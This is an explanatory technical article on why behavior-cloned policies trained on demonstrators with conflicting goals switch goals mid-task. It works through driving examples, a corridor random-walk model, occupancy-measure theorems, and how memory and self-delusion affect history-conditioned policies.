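# Goal switching and incoherent intentions in policies that imitate people with conflicting aims

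## What is goal switching in an imitation policy, and where was it first seen?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action an agent could take, given what the agent observes. One way to get a policy is to record people, called demonstrators, doing a task and train a neural network to predict their actions. If the demonstrators had different goals, the network may learn to start on one person's goal and then drop it for another's, although nothing has happened to justify the change. This behavior is called goal switching, or dithering when it happens so often that the agent makes little progress toward any goal.

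The standard example is a fork in the road where some drivers want to go left and others want to go right. A camera behind the windscreen takes the same picture for all of them, because it doesn't record where each driver intends to go. The recordings therefore pair the same image with both left and right steering, and a network trained on them cannot match both.

### Behavior cloning and its loss

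Behavior cloning means training a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrators' actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as learning a mapping from states to actions without an explicit model of the reward. So the method has no place for what a demonstrator was after. It has pairs, each consisting of a state s and the action a that somebody took there, and for N such pairs the usual loss is

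L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s. A pair adds little to the loss if the policy gave a high probability to what the demonstrator did, and a lot if it gave a low one. Training adjusts the network until the average is as small as possible.

If six of ten recordings of the fork go left and four go right, and the policy gives left a probability of p, the average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). It is smallest at p = 0.6, where it is about 0.67 (with natural logarithms). At p = 0.99, it is about 1.85. The clone with the lowest loss therefore reproduces the drivers' disagreement in its own probabilities. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. With unlimited data, minimizing this loss amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence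 (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the demonstrators' actions and the policy's.

The loss also scores each pair separately. Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, write out the assumption behind this, which most papers leave implicit. Under this assumption, the probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the single-step probabilities, each of which depends only on the current state. Such a policy is memoryless, meaning it has no record of how the agent reached that state.

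### Two early reports

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 45 output units stood for one curvature between sharp left and sharp right, and the van followed whichever unit was most active. The van could follow a 400-meter path through a wood at half a meter per second. But Pomerleau notes that at a fork the network may output "two widely discrepant travel directions, one for each choice", and that its steering direction then often oscillates.

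The network had learned to find a road, and the image now contained two. Presumably this produced two peaks of activity, about equally high, in the row of units, and a small change in the image was enough to make the other peak higher. This was not yet a case of imitating people who disagree, because Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images, each labeled with the one curvature that would bring the vehicle back to the road's center.

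Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, quoted Pomerleau's remark almost thirty years later and traced the problem to the drivers. They argued that behavior cloning assumes the action is a function of the observation, a = E(o). This is roughly true on an open lane, but at an intersection the action also depends on the driver's internal state, a = E(o, h), where h includes the destination. The training data do not include h, so even a clone that had learned to turn properly and avoid collisions would "wander the streets, making arbitrary decisions at intersections."

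They addressed this by recording a small part of h. Demonstrators pressed a button for left, right or straight on as they approached an intersection, and the network received that command along with the image. In the version that worked best, the command selected one of several output branches, so the network could not learn to ignore it. They trained on two hours of human driving in a simulated town and tested on 50 trips, each at least a kilometer from start to goal. The clone completed 20 percent of the trips without commands and 88 percent with the branched design. In a second town not used in training, it completed about a quarter without commands and 64 percent with the branched design.

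The 20 percent does not measure how often the car abandoned a turn, because a car with no information about its destination will usually miss it even if it drives steadily. In the training town, the clone without a command drove the farthest between infractions, 5.76 km against 2.34 km for the branched version. Codevilla and colleagues explain that it was free to take the simpler route at each intersection. It seems to have managed individual turns well enough.

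Both reports predate current driving models, which generally receive some description of the route. *LaWanle* (2026), a comparison of such models, lists turn commands, written route directions, and target points 40, 60 and 80 meters ahead. The old problem still appears to some extent when the description is too coarse. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) shows its model at a Y-shaped junction with the command "go straight", which fits neither branch, and the model drives hesitantly into the area between them. Models can also ignore clear commands. Wu, Steiner and Schmidt (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, found that planners ignored over 30 percent of commands at intersections when the command differed from the one the recorded driver had followed. They blame this partly on data that pair each scene with a single command, which gives a model little chance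 to learn that the command matters.

### Different ends and different means

Drivers who take different roads at a fork want to reach different places, while drivers who pass a parked truck on different sides may want to reach the same place and differ only in how they get there. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) gives a driving example of each. Drivers can turn left or right at an intersection, and they can take the same bend with different combinations of steering and acceleration. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) mentions a robot arm that can approach an object from either side.

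The loss treats these cases alike, as one state with two recorded actions, but the disagreement lasts longer in one than in the other. Drivers who pass the truck on different sides no longer disagree once they are past it, while drivers with different destinations disagree again at later forks. A policy that switches between sides of the truck therefore risks a collision for a few seconds and, if it gets past, still reaches its destination. A policy that keeps switching between exits may never reach any destination, even if it makes no driving errors. A turn command specifies which road to take but not which side of the truck to pass on.

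Strictly, goal switching is a change in the outcome a policy pursues, not in its method. The distinction is a bit blurry, because one can always describe "get past the truck on the left" as a separate goal. A workable test is whether both demonstrators would have been content with the same final outcome. Large collections of behavior usually contain disagreements about both goals and methods. Video PreTraining, a Minecraft model that OpenAI trained on online videos, learned from players with different projects and different ways of carrying them out.

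### What a policy does when the labels conflict

One possible result is averaging. Suppose the policy's output can have only a single peak, such as a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles. Then −log π grows with the squared distance between the predicted angle and the recorded one, and the mean of the recorded angles gives the smallest average loss. If five drivers steer 30 degrees left and five steer 30 degrees right, the mean is zero, which sends the car straight ahead into whatever is between the two roads. The average squared error is 900 for driving straight ahead and 1,800 for always taking the same road, so minimizing the loss produces a policy that crashes.

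Datres and colleagues saw this on a physical surgical robot. Their demonstrations showed two ways of grasping a piece of tissue. A policy trained by regression averaged the two and failed every attempt. They point out that averaging is sometimes harmless, because the action in the middle may happen to be valid.

Many policy designs can represent both options, including diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action through repeated small corrections and which Diffusion Policy brought into wide use in robotics. Such a policy can correctly assign probability 0.5 to left and 0.5 to right. But if it samples independently at every step, it will often switch between them. Over five steps of the approach, there are 32 equally likely sequences of lefts and rights, and only two keep to one side throughout. The policy therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of a steady approach, even though every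 driver in the data made one and the probabilities at each step are exactly right.

The example assumes that the view stays the same whatever the car has done. Once the car is clearly in the left lane, most recordings from that position will come from drivers going left, so the draws are no longer even. Even so, representing several strategies "does not prevent mid-execution switching", as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) remark in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robotics. Switching can also happen without randomness. Pomerleau's network always took its most active unit, but it still oscillated because the image kept changing.

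The third possibility is single-mode collapse, in which one of the options disappears. Take the policy from before, with 0.6 on left and 0.4 on right, and let the car always execute the more probable action. It goes left ten times out of ten. Training can produce the same result without any such rule. Hsiao and colleagues had a simulated robot arm reach for four targets and collected 600 demonstrations for each. The clone that received no label for the target reached the four targets 98, 18, 6 and 11 times in 100 attempts each. (The demonstrators were themselves trained policies, so nobody's hesitation or carelessness explains the imbalance.)

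How much collapse matters depends on whether the lost option was an end or a means. In the work of Hsiao and colleagues it was an end, and a clone that has nearly lost three targets is useless to anyone who wants one of them. In the tissue-grasping task of Datres and colleagues, either of two grasps would work, and a policy that had lost one of them during training still succeeded 85 percent of the time. Collapse to a single goal also has an advantage, because it rules out goal switching.

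In both averaging and collapse, the policy fails to match the demonstrators' probabilities at the fork, and a more flexible network or better training might fix this. Switching is harder to attribute to poor fitting, because a memoryless policy with the lowest possible loss can still switch goals.

Erratic behavior can also be mistaken for goal switching. Machado and Antonelo tested something close to a modern version of the fork in the road. They trained clones on 34 routes that an automatic controller drove through the intersections of a simulated town, and they hid the planned route from the clones. The regression clone repeated one path on every run. A plain diffusion clone varied so much that, at some points in training, one run covered about 5 units of distance and another 365. Machado and Antonelo report that this variation did not consistently correspond to different decisions at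 intersections. At least some of it probably came from poor perception. When they added a regression loss that served only to improve the network's visual features, the average distance at the best point in training rose from about 52 units to 305, though the policy still drew its actions at random.

Common robotics benchmarks offer little help in telling these things apart, because a policy can do well on them and hardly ever encounter a real conflict. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct courses of action the recordings contain for similar states. They found between 1.0 and about 1.2 on five standard simulated benchmarks, and nearly 2.3 in their own tissue-grasping data when they looked far enough ahead.

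### When a change of goal is right

People change their goals too, often sensibly. A driver heading for the left road may see a barrier across it and take the right one instead. The definition of goal switching therefore excludes changes justified by new information. *PlanContext* (2026), a test for driving models, shows that timing matters too by changing the navigation command during the drive. In some scenes the car can still make the new turn, and in others it is already committed to the old route. A good driver would presumably obey the new command in the first case and might well keep to the old route in the second.

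A faithful copy should therefore switch sometimes. Suppose 5 in 100 drivers who start toward the left road turn back, all because of the barrier. A clone that turns back in the same 5 cases is copying them correctly. If it turns back in 30 cases but the barrier is there in only 5, the other 25 are goal switching.

The count is harder when the recording leaves out the reason. If those five drivers turned back because of a phone call, the data show five turns with no visible cause, and a clone that fits the data well will turn back at random at about the same rate. Its tracks on the map may look the same as the drivers', even though it has no reason to turn back.

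## Why can a policy without memory give up a goal halfway?

In simple cases, one can calculate how often a perfectly trained memoryless policy gives up a goal halfway. Perfect training here means unlimited recordings and the lowest possible loss.

### The goal is redrawn at every step

Take one state s and count what people did there. Say they passed through it 1,000 times, 700 times while pursuing goal A and 300 times while pursuing goal B. In this state, people pursuing A turn left 90 percent of the time, and people pursuing B turn left 10 percent of the time. The recordings then contain 630 + 30 = 660 left turns, and the clone with the lowest loss turns left with probability 0.66. In general,

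π(a | s) = Σ_g P(g | s) π_g(a | s),

where π_g(a | s) is the probability that someone pursuing g takes action a in state s, and P(g | s) is the share of visits to s made by people pursuing g. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, give the same formula. In their version g can be anything the recordings leave out, such as an instruction or the identity of the person.

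P(g | s) is a share of visits to s, not of people. Someone who stands still in s for one step is counted twice, so people who hesitate in a place have more influence on what the clone does there.

One can sample an action from this formula by drawing a goal with probability P(g | s), then doing what people pursuing that goal do in s. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, sampled the clone of several experts this way. At each state, they drew an expert and then an action from that expert. The policy receives only the current state, so nothing carries over from one draw to the next. The clone stores no goal and in effect draws one again from the current state at every step.

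This causes trouble when people with different goals pass through the same state but act differently there. It does no harm where all goals call for the same action, as on an open lane, and little harm where the state reveals the goal, because P(g | s) is then close to 1 for a single goal.

### The corridor

In a simple example, a corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and a walk stops at either end. Half the demonstrators walk from cell 1 to cell 10, and the other half walk from cell 9 to cell 0. Each takes nine steps without turning round.

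In each cell from 1 to 9, as many people walk right as left, so P(right | s) is 1/2. In these cells, the clone therefore follows a fair random walk, stepping left or right with equal probability.

Let h(i) be the probability that the clone reaches cell 10 from cell i. It is 0 at cell 0 and 1 at cell 10, and in between it is the average of its values at the two neighboring cells, h(i) = ½h(i − 1) + ½h(i + 1). Only a straight line satisfies this, so h(i) = i/10. A clone that starts in cell 1 therefore reaches cell 10 with probability 1/10, although every demonstrator who started there did so. In half of its runs, it steps back into cell 0 on its first move. The runs that reach cell 10 take 33 steps on average. The probability that a run from cell 1 goes straight across, as a demonstrator would, is 1/512.

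The clone's averages, however, match the demonstrators'. A similar equation gives the expected number of steps from cell i as i(10 − i), which is 9 from either starting cell, the same as for the demonstrators. Ten percent of the runs from cell 1 and 90 percent of the runs from cell 9 end on the right, so half of all runs end on each side, as in the data. The clone also visits each cell between the ends once per run on average, as the demonstrators do.

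A longer corridor makes the failure worse. If the last cell is number N, the chance of crossing from cell 1 falls to 1/N, but the expected length is still N − 1 steps, the same as a demonstrator's.

Now suppose 60 percent of the demonstrators walk right and 40 percent walk left. The clone steps right with probability 0.6 in every cell, and its chance of reaching cell 10 from cell i becomes

h(i) = (1 − (2/3)^i) / (1 − (2/3)^10),

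where 2/3 is the ratio of 0.4 to 0.6. From cell 1, this is about 34 percent. From cell 9, the chance of reaching cell 10 is about 99.1 percent, which leaves 0.9 percent for the walk to cell 0 that every demonstrator completed from there.

| | Demonstrators | Clone, 50/50 data | Clone, 60/40 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in cell 10 | 50% or 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Average steps per run | 9 | 9 | 9 |
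| Average visits to each cell from 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crossings completed from cell 1 | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| Crossings completed from cell 9 | 100% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Crossings completed overall | 100% | 10% | 21% |

The people walking left made up 40 percent of the data, yet the clone almost never completes their journey, because a small disadvantage at each step adds up over nine cells. 40 percent of the clone's runs do end in cell 0, matching the data, but nearly all of them started in cell 1 and turned back. Someone who checked only where the runs ended might conclude that the policy had learned both goals.

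If the clone always took the more probable action, it would walk right from every cell. It would complete every crossing from cell 1 and none from cell 9. So at least here, single-mode collapse completes 60 percent of all crossings, almost three times as many as sampling from a faithful copy of the probabilities. But the clone would never reach cell 0, and the averages would no longer match.

### When the clone commits

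If everyone instead starts in the middle, in cell 5, and half go each way, the clone's first step is still a coin flip. But only people going to 10 enter cell 6, and only people going to 0 enter cell 4. After one step, P(g | s) is therefore 1 for a single goal, and the clone walks straight to the end. Its runs are exactly like the demonstrators' because its position is enough to determine the goal, without a memory of earlier steps.

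In an intermediate case, people start in cells 3 and 7 and walk to the far ends, so their paths overlap only in cells 3 to 7. Once the clone steps outside that stretch, it keeps going in the same direction. Starting from cell 3, it completes the crossing with probability 1/6. In general, with an even split and an overlap of k cells, the chance of completing the crossing is 1/(k + 1).

Goal switching therefore requires more than a branch point. People with different goals must also cross the same states after their paths have differed. They may share a long stretch, as in the corridor, or only a single state. For example, suppose two footpaths cross in a field, and everyone from the west continues east while everyone from the south continues north. A memoryless clone that arrives from the west may leave to the north. Ghugare and colleagues use a similar example with five states. Nobody in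 their data goes from state 2 to state 4, but the clone sometimes does, because it can enter state 3 on one person's path and leave it on another's.

Ghugare and colleagues are interested in such combined paths because they can be useful. Someone who knows the way from the airport to the taxi stand, and from the taxi stand to a museum, can get from the airport to the museum without having made that trip before. Reinforcement learning researchers call this stitching. The clone also joins pieces of different journeys, but at random and without a destination that would make one join better than another.

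### The general result about visits

The matching averages in the corridor follow from a general theorem. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times per run that an agent is in state s and takes action a. For any group of people who each follow their own policy from start to finish, there is a memoryless policy with the same x(s, a) for every state and action. It takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/x(s), where x(s) is the expected number of visits to s per run, and perfect cloning learns these same probabilities.

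The clone visits each state as often, on average, as the demonstrators do. The expected visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus the expected arrivals from other states. Those arrivals depend only on how often each action occurs in each state, not on who took it or why. The expected visits of the demonstrators and the clone therefore satisfy the same equations, and if the visits are finite, the solutions are also the same. In the 50/50 case, for example, half of all runs start in cell 1 of the corridor, and moves left from cell 2 add an average of half a visit per run. Cell 1 therefore gets one expected visit per run, both for people with fixed goals and for a clone that flips a coin.

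An early version of the theorem appeared in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966). The memoryless rule takes each decision with the probability that the original rule would have taken it in that state at that time. The proof goes one step at a time. If both rules reach every state equally often at time t, they also take every decision equally often at time t, and so they reach every state equally often at time t + 1. The result holds for any original rule, however much of the past it uses. Applying it to a crowd also requires treating the crowd as a single rule. *A property of sequential control processes* (Strauch and Veinott, 1966) justifies this by showing that picking a rule at random at the start is equivalent to following some single rule.

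Derman and Strauch used the word "memoryless" more loosely than machine-learning researchers do now, because their rule may depend on the time step. In the corridor, a person walking right is in cell 1 + t at step t and a person walking left is in cell 9 − t, so they are in the same cell only at step 4, in cell 5. A clone given the time step would walk steadily to cell 5, flip a coin once to choose a direction, and continue to that end. It would complete half of its crossings, compared with a tenth for the clone without the time step. Both clones match the demonstrators' visits exactly, so the theorem alone doesn't determine how often a clone gives up.

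In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove a very general form of the result for policies without a clock, covering continuous states and actions. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits Borkar with a 1988 proof of the simpler version for discounted rewards, in which later steps count for less. Laroche and colleagues believed that nobody had formally proved even this version.

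### Conditions

The theorem assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is often false when the state is a camera image, because two places that look alike can lead to different places. The clone must also start in the same states as the demonstrators, in the same proportions. If the corridor clone always starts in cell 1, 90 percent of its runs end in cell 0 and the split is no longer even. The clone must also sample its actions, because always taking the most probable one changes how often it visits each state.

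Without discounting, the expected visits also have to be finite. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes that every policy finishes in finite expected time. The corridor doesn't meet this assumption, because a policy could move back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever. Laroche and colleagues assume much less. In a world with finitely many states, it is enough that the demonstrators' own expected visits are finite, as they are in the corridor.

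This condition matters when, for example, half the people in a room stay forever and half leave immediately and never return. A policy without a clock has a fixed probability of leaving at each step, so it eventually leaves if that probability is above zero and never leaves if it is zero. No fixed probability keeps half of all runs in the room forever. A policy with a clock can do this by leaving with probability 1/2 at the first step and never afterwards.

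The same example shows what can go wrong with long-run averages, the natural measure for tasks that never end. Derman and Strauch report that policies without a clock suffice for these averages if every rule that fixes one action per state leaves at most one group of states in which the system can settle. The room does not meet this condition, because always staying leaves two such groups, inside and outside. Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes treats the long-run case at length. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), which follows the textbook here, calls worlds "unichain" if they meet such a condition and notes that the starting state then does not affect the long-run shares.

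Discounting removes the worry about infinite visits, but it also changes which policy matches. Laroche and colleagues point out that one must then weight each recorded step by the discount, whereas ordinary cloning counts all steps equally. In the corridor, the weighting helps a little. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the first step of a walk from cell 1 counts fully, while the last step of a walk from cell 9, also taken in cell 1, counts only 0.43. The weighted clone steps right from cell 1 with probability 0.70 and completes 26 percent of its crossings instead of 10 percent. It has no more memory than before and only gives more weight to people near the start of their walks.

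### Why average reward survives

Suppose each action in each state earns a fixed reward r(s, a), and a run's score is the sum of its rewards. The average score is then Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), so two policies with the same expected visits x(s, a) have the same average score, whatever the rewards are. If each step in the corridor earns −1 point, the demonstrators and the clone both average −9. If instead the only reward is 100 points for reaching cell 10, both average 50 with the 50/50 data.

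Zhan and colleagues tested clones on a 10 × 10 grid where the agent starts in a random cell and loses one point per step until it reaches a corner. They trained pairs of experts, recorded a million steps with a single expert acting throughout each run, and trained clones on the recordings without labels showing which expert was acting. As the theorem predicts, the clones scored about the same as the experts. A pair of fairly good experts averaged −16.74 and their clone −16.67, while a pair of poor experts averaged −44.59 and their clone −44.52.

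Zhan and colleagues also trained a pair of experts to be useless to copy. These experts scored −16.24 and their clone −44.27. The experts took detours and stood still in places where this would delay a clone, and from two cells next to the goal their expected score was about −100, the maximum loss for a run. This is probably another case of the room that some people never leave, rather than a contradiction of the theorem. An expert that stands still forever has infinite expected visits to its cell, and the scores are finite only because they cut off all travel times at 100 steps.

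Real clones also learn from limited data. For finite worlds with discounted rewards, *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) gives an error bound that, when recordings are weighted equally, is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so four times as many recordings halve it. More data therefore bring the clone's average reward closer to the demonstrators', but they don't eliminate goal switching. In the corridor, they bring the rate of completed crossings closer to 10 percent.

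The theorem also describes a clone that is better trained than many real ones. Hsiao and colleagues collected robot-arm demonstrations with four targets. A perfect clone of those demonstrations would have chosen each target equally often, but theirs chose the same one almost every time.

### Why completing a journey does not survive

Whether a run completed a journey depends on both where it started and where it ended. Expected visits record how many runs started in cell 1 and how many ended in cell 10, but not how many did both. In the 50/50 corridor, the clone gets both totals right but pairs starts with the wrong ends. Most of the runs that reach cell 10 started next to it, in cell 9.

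One can see the mismatch after only two steps. Of the people who pass through cell 5, half are in cell 7 two steps later and half are in cell 3. The clone is in cell 7 a quarter of the time, in cell 3 a quarter of the time, and back in cell 5 the other half. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) writes the clone's movement over one step as a weighted average of the individual policies' movements. If the matrices R and L describe one step of walking right and one step of walking left, the clone's step between the ends is ½R + ½L. Two steps give

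(½R + ½L)² = ¼R² + ¼L² + ¼RL + ¼LR,

while the demonstrators' two steps are ½R² + ½L². The terms RL and LR are changes of direction that nobody made. Ghugare and colleagues prove the general point that a clone can match people's average visits and still have a different distribution of futures from a given state.

A clone can lose track of a plan even if the person it imitates has no conflicting goals. Laroche and colleagues describe a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops, in a world with only one state. If the policy acts nine times and stops on the tenth step, its memoryless clone, trained without discounting, stops with probability 1/10 at every step. The average length is still ten steps, but one run in ten stops immediately, and about one in eight lasts more than twenty steps. A memoryless cook who should stir nine times and then serve would sometimes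 serve without stirring. Laroche and colleagues also prove that the clone gives some probability to everything the original policy could do, so it will occasionally get the sequence right by luck.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a clone will match the experts' average score when the reward depends on the past, as it does in many real tasks. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024), a study of how to imitate people with changing intentions, includes a task in which an agent has to visit several landmarks in any order. The agent earns 10 points for each landmark it hasn't visited before and loses 0.1 per step. The cloned policy's only input is the agent's position, so it has no record of past landmarks or of the next one, and an expert may take opposite actions in the same place depending on where it is heading. With two landmarks, the experts scored 15.19 and the clone −8.69. With five, the experts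 scored 40.09 and the clone −6.25. Goal switching is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the clone was trained on only 50 demonstrations and may also average opposite movements or drift into places the experts never visited.

They add that models of quite different intentions can produce the same visits, so an imitation method that tries to match visits directly can also miss the intentions. IQ-Learn, one such method, scored −8.67 with four landmarks, while the experts scored 29.14. But it did as well as the experts on a task of carrying boxes to a truck, even though the recordings left out the experts' intentions there too.

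In most of these examples, the recordings contain the missing information in the order of the steps, which the cloning loss ignores. Shuffling all the pairs from the corridor before training would produce the same clone. If aimless walkers had started in cells 1 and 9 and flipped a coin at every step, over many runs they would have left the same pairs in the same proportions. A memoryless clone therefore cannot reflect the difference between people who crossed the corridor on purpose and people who drifted across.

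## When does a policy that remembers its past keep to one goal?

A history-conditioned policy takes a stretch of past observations or actions as input, along with the current state. If this stretch reaches back to the start of the run and the policy fits unlimited data perfectly, the policy keeps to a goal exactly as reliably as the demonstrators did. In some tasks, though, the mechanism that keeps the policy to one goal also leads it to false conclusions about the world. Real policies also have shorter memories and far less data.

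### How past actions become evidence

With h for the history so far, the policy with the lowest loss is

π(a | h) = Σ_g P(g | h) π_g(a | h),

which is the memoryless formula with the history in place of the state. P(g | h) is the share of people pursuing g among everyone with the same history. After an action a, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | h, a) = P(g | h) π_g(a | h) / π(a | h).

A goal becomes more probable if the people pursuing it take action a more often than average. The network doesn't have to calculate this, because matching people's action frequencies after every history has the same effect.

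In the corridor, where half the demonstrators walk from cell 1 to cell 10 and half from cell 9 to cell 0, remembering one step is enough to keep a clone to one goal. Every demonstrator who enters cell 5 from cell 4 goes on to cell 6, so a clone given the previous cell does the same. The first step is also certain, because the only demonstrators in cell 1 with no previous cell are those who start there, and they all walk toward cell 10. This clone completes every crossing, while the memoryless clone completes 10 percent.

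Evidence usually builds up more slowly. Suppose goals A and B are equally common, and at every step people with goal A turn left 70 percent of the time and people with goal B 30 percent. Each left turn then multiplies the odds of A by 7/3, and each right turn divides them by 7/3. Once the agent has made four more left turns than right, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the probability of A is about 97 percent. The agent now turns left 69 percent of the time, almost like someone with goal A. On average, the agent takes a little over nine steps to get four turns ahead in either direction.

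In about 3 percent of the runs that reach a 97 percent probability for A, the agent later settles on B for good. Of the people with the same record, 3 percent were pursuing B all along and happened to begin with unusually many left turns. The agent's runs look like theirs, so they are not examples of goal switching.

The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of each action given everything before it. The policy matches the demonstrators on all of these probabilities, so if it starts where they started, it produces each of their complete runs as often as they did. It also changes goals as often as they did. A memoryless clone matches only how often they visited each state on average. Seo and Unhelkar model changes of goal explicitly. Their method infers the likely sequence of intentions behind each demonstration and learns how probable each change is in each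 state.

Memory also helps a policy copy changes that people make for good reasons. In *BEAC*, Tahara and Matsubara (2025) consider the task of removing a rock buried in sand. A person explores until they have a good idea of where the rock is, then starts to move it. A single observation doesn't show whether they know enough to start, so the policy estimates the hidden situation from past observations and actions before choosing whether to explore or move the rock.

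### When a policy's own actions mislead it

The update treats the policy's own action as if a demonstrator had chosen it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can make a policy wrongly certain, using an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, but the recordings leave this knowledge out. A perfect clone opens a box at random. After choosing a box but before seeing what is inside, it predicts the prize with certainty, because every box the expert opened contained it. The correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

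The error does more damage when the agent can try again. Suppose a room has two doors. One is locked, and the other is stiff and opens on half of all pushes. The demonstrators know which is which and push the stiff door nine times out of ten. A clone that doesn't know this pushes the left door, and it stays shut.

If a demonstrator had pushed the left door, the push would be 9 to 1 evidence that the left door is the stiff one, and the failure would be 2 to 1 evidence against. Together they give odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent. The clone acts on these odds even though its own push was a coin flip and is no evidence about the doors. The correct probability, based on the failure alone, is 33 percent. After a second failed push on the same door, the clone's probability rises to 95 percent, while the correct one falls to 20 percent. The clone's probability of pushing the left door therefore rises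 from 0.50 to 0.75 after the first failure and to 0.86 after the second.

Now suppose that both doors open easily and lead to different rooms, and the demonstrators differ only in which room they want. A step toward the left door makes the clone more likely to continue to the left room. Nothing it sees later can prove this wrong, because the clone has adopted a goal rather than a belief about the world.

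The formulas show the difference. Let θ stand for whatever the demonstrators knew or wanted and the recordings leave out, and let o be what the agent observes after its action. An observer watching a demonstrator should use

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

An agent that acted without knowing θ must drop the factor P(a | θ) if θ is a fact about the doors, because θ then also affects what happens after a push, and keeping the factor biases every later prediction. If θ is only a goal, it has no effect on o once the action is fixed, so the clone can keep the factor and act like a person with that goal.

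In many recordings, people's actions depend on what they know as well as on their goals. For example, drivers who take a mountain road in winter have usually fitted snow chains. A clone that turns onto that road without chains may keep to its destination but still drive as if it had them.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert they imitated chose the best arm 60 percent of the time and each other arm 10 percent of the time. If a model treats its own choices as evidence of which arm is best, choosing an arm multiplies its odds against any other arm by six, and losing divides them by three. Choosing an arm and losing therefore doubles those odds. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, a model that did this settled on a wrong arm twice. In one of these runs, it pulled the same bad arm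 19 times and won five of the 20 rounds. A model that did not treat its own choices as evidence found the best arm in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the doubling follows from the probabilities.

To train a policy without this error, Ortega and colleagues let the agent act and then ask an expert who knows the hidden facts what they would have done at that point. Recordings alone are generally not enough, however many there are, because the agent may choose a different action from the recorded one, and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. They described this as an open problem in 2021. They expect the error to do little harm where the observations soon reveal the hidden facts, as when a sign shows which door is locked.

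### Drawing a goal once or at every step

The same correction, applied to goals, keeps the agent from committing to one. In the example with 70 and 30 percent, an agent that did not treat its own actions as evidence would always consider A and B equally likely, because nothing else it observes bears on its goal. It would therefore turn left with probability one half at every step. After 100 steps, a person with a fixed goal has made on average about 40 more turns in one direction than in the other, compared with about 8 for the corrected agent.

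The agent can also draw a goal once at the start, with the probability that a demonstrator would have it, and then act like a demonstrator with that goal until the end. Redrawing the goal at every step produces the same runs in the same proportions, and so does no harm, if each draw comes from a P(g | h) that takes the agent's earlier actions into account. With a single draw, the agent doesn't have to infer its goal from its past behavior, but the designer needs a model with a separate policy for each goal.

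Research on exploration in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) also found that the timing of the draw matters. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) study an agent that is unsure how its environment works. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one possible environment from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment until the episode ends. They prove that the expected reward lost by not knowing the true environment grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

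In this literature, "dithering" means adding randomness to individual actions, such as by occasionally choosing one at random. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls it the most widely used exploration method and contrasts it with "deep" exploration, in which an agent keeps moving in one direction for many steps to learn something at the end.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband et al., 2016) compared two nearly identical agents on chains of different lengths, where the best policy was to go right at every step. Both agents had several estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring. One picked an estimate at random at the start of each episode and kept it, while the other picked again at every step. Only the agent that kept its estimate did well on long chains within the 2,000 episodes allowed. For methods that don't explore over several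 steps, the paper gives a lower bound on the expected learning time of 99 + 2^(N − 11) episodes for a chain of N states, which is more than 500,000 episodes at 30 states.

The comparison with cloning is imperfect because these agents draw a guess about the environment and correct it between episodes, whereas a clone draws a goal. In both cases, an agent that keeps its draw ignores what it learns in the meantime. In the room with two doors, an agent that had drawn "the left door is the stiff one" would go on pushing it until the episode ended. Tasks without a natural end also require a choice of how long to keep a draw. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) describes the usual solution, which is to impose artificial episodes and hold the policy fixed within each.

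### A memory shorter than the task

A policy that remembers only the last ten seconds can only use evidence from those ten seconds. Two drivers with different destinations may follow the same motorway for ten minutes before their routes divide. When the policy reaches the exit, its memory contains only motorway driving, so it chooses between the routes according to how many drivers took each, regardless of what it did before joining the motorway.

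A pause can have the same effect without any shared road. Suppose everyone in the corridor stops for one step in cell 5. For a clone that remembers one step, the previous and current cells are then both cell 5, so it chooses either direction with equal probability, and half of its crossings fail. If people stop in three cells, it completes a quarter of its crossings. If they stop in all nine, it completes a tenth, the same as with no memory. Remembering two steps would fix this, but a pause of n steps needs a memory of n + 1.

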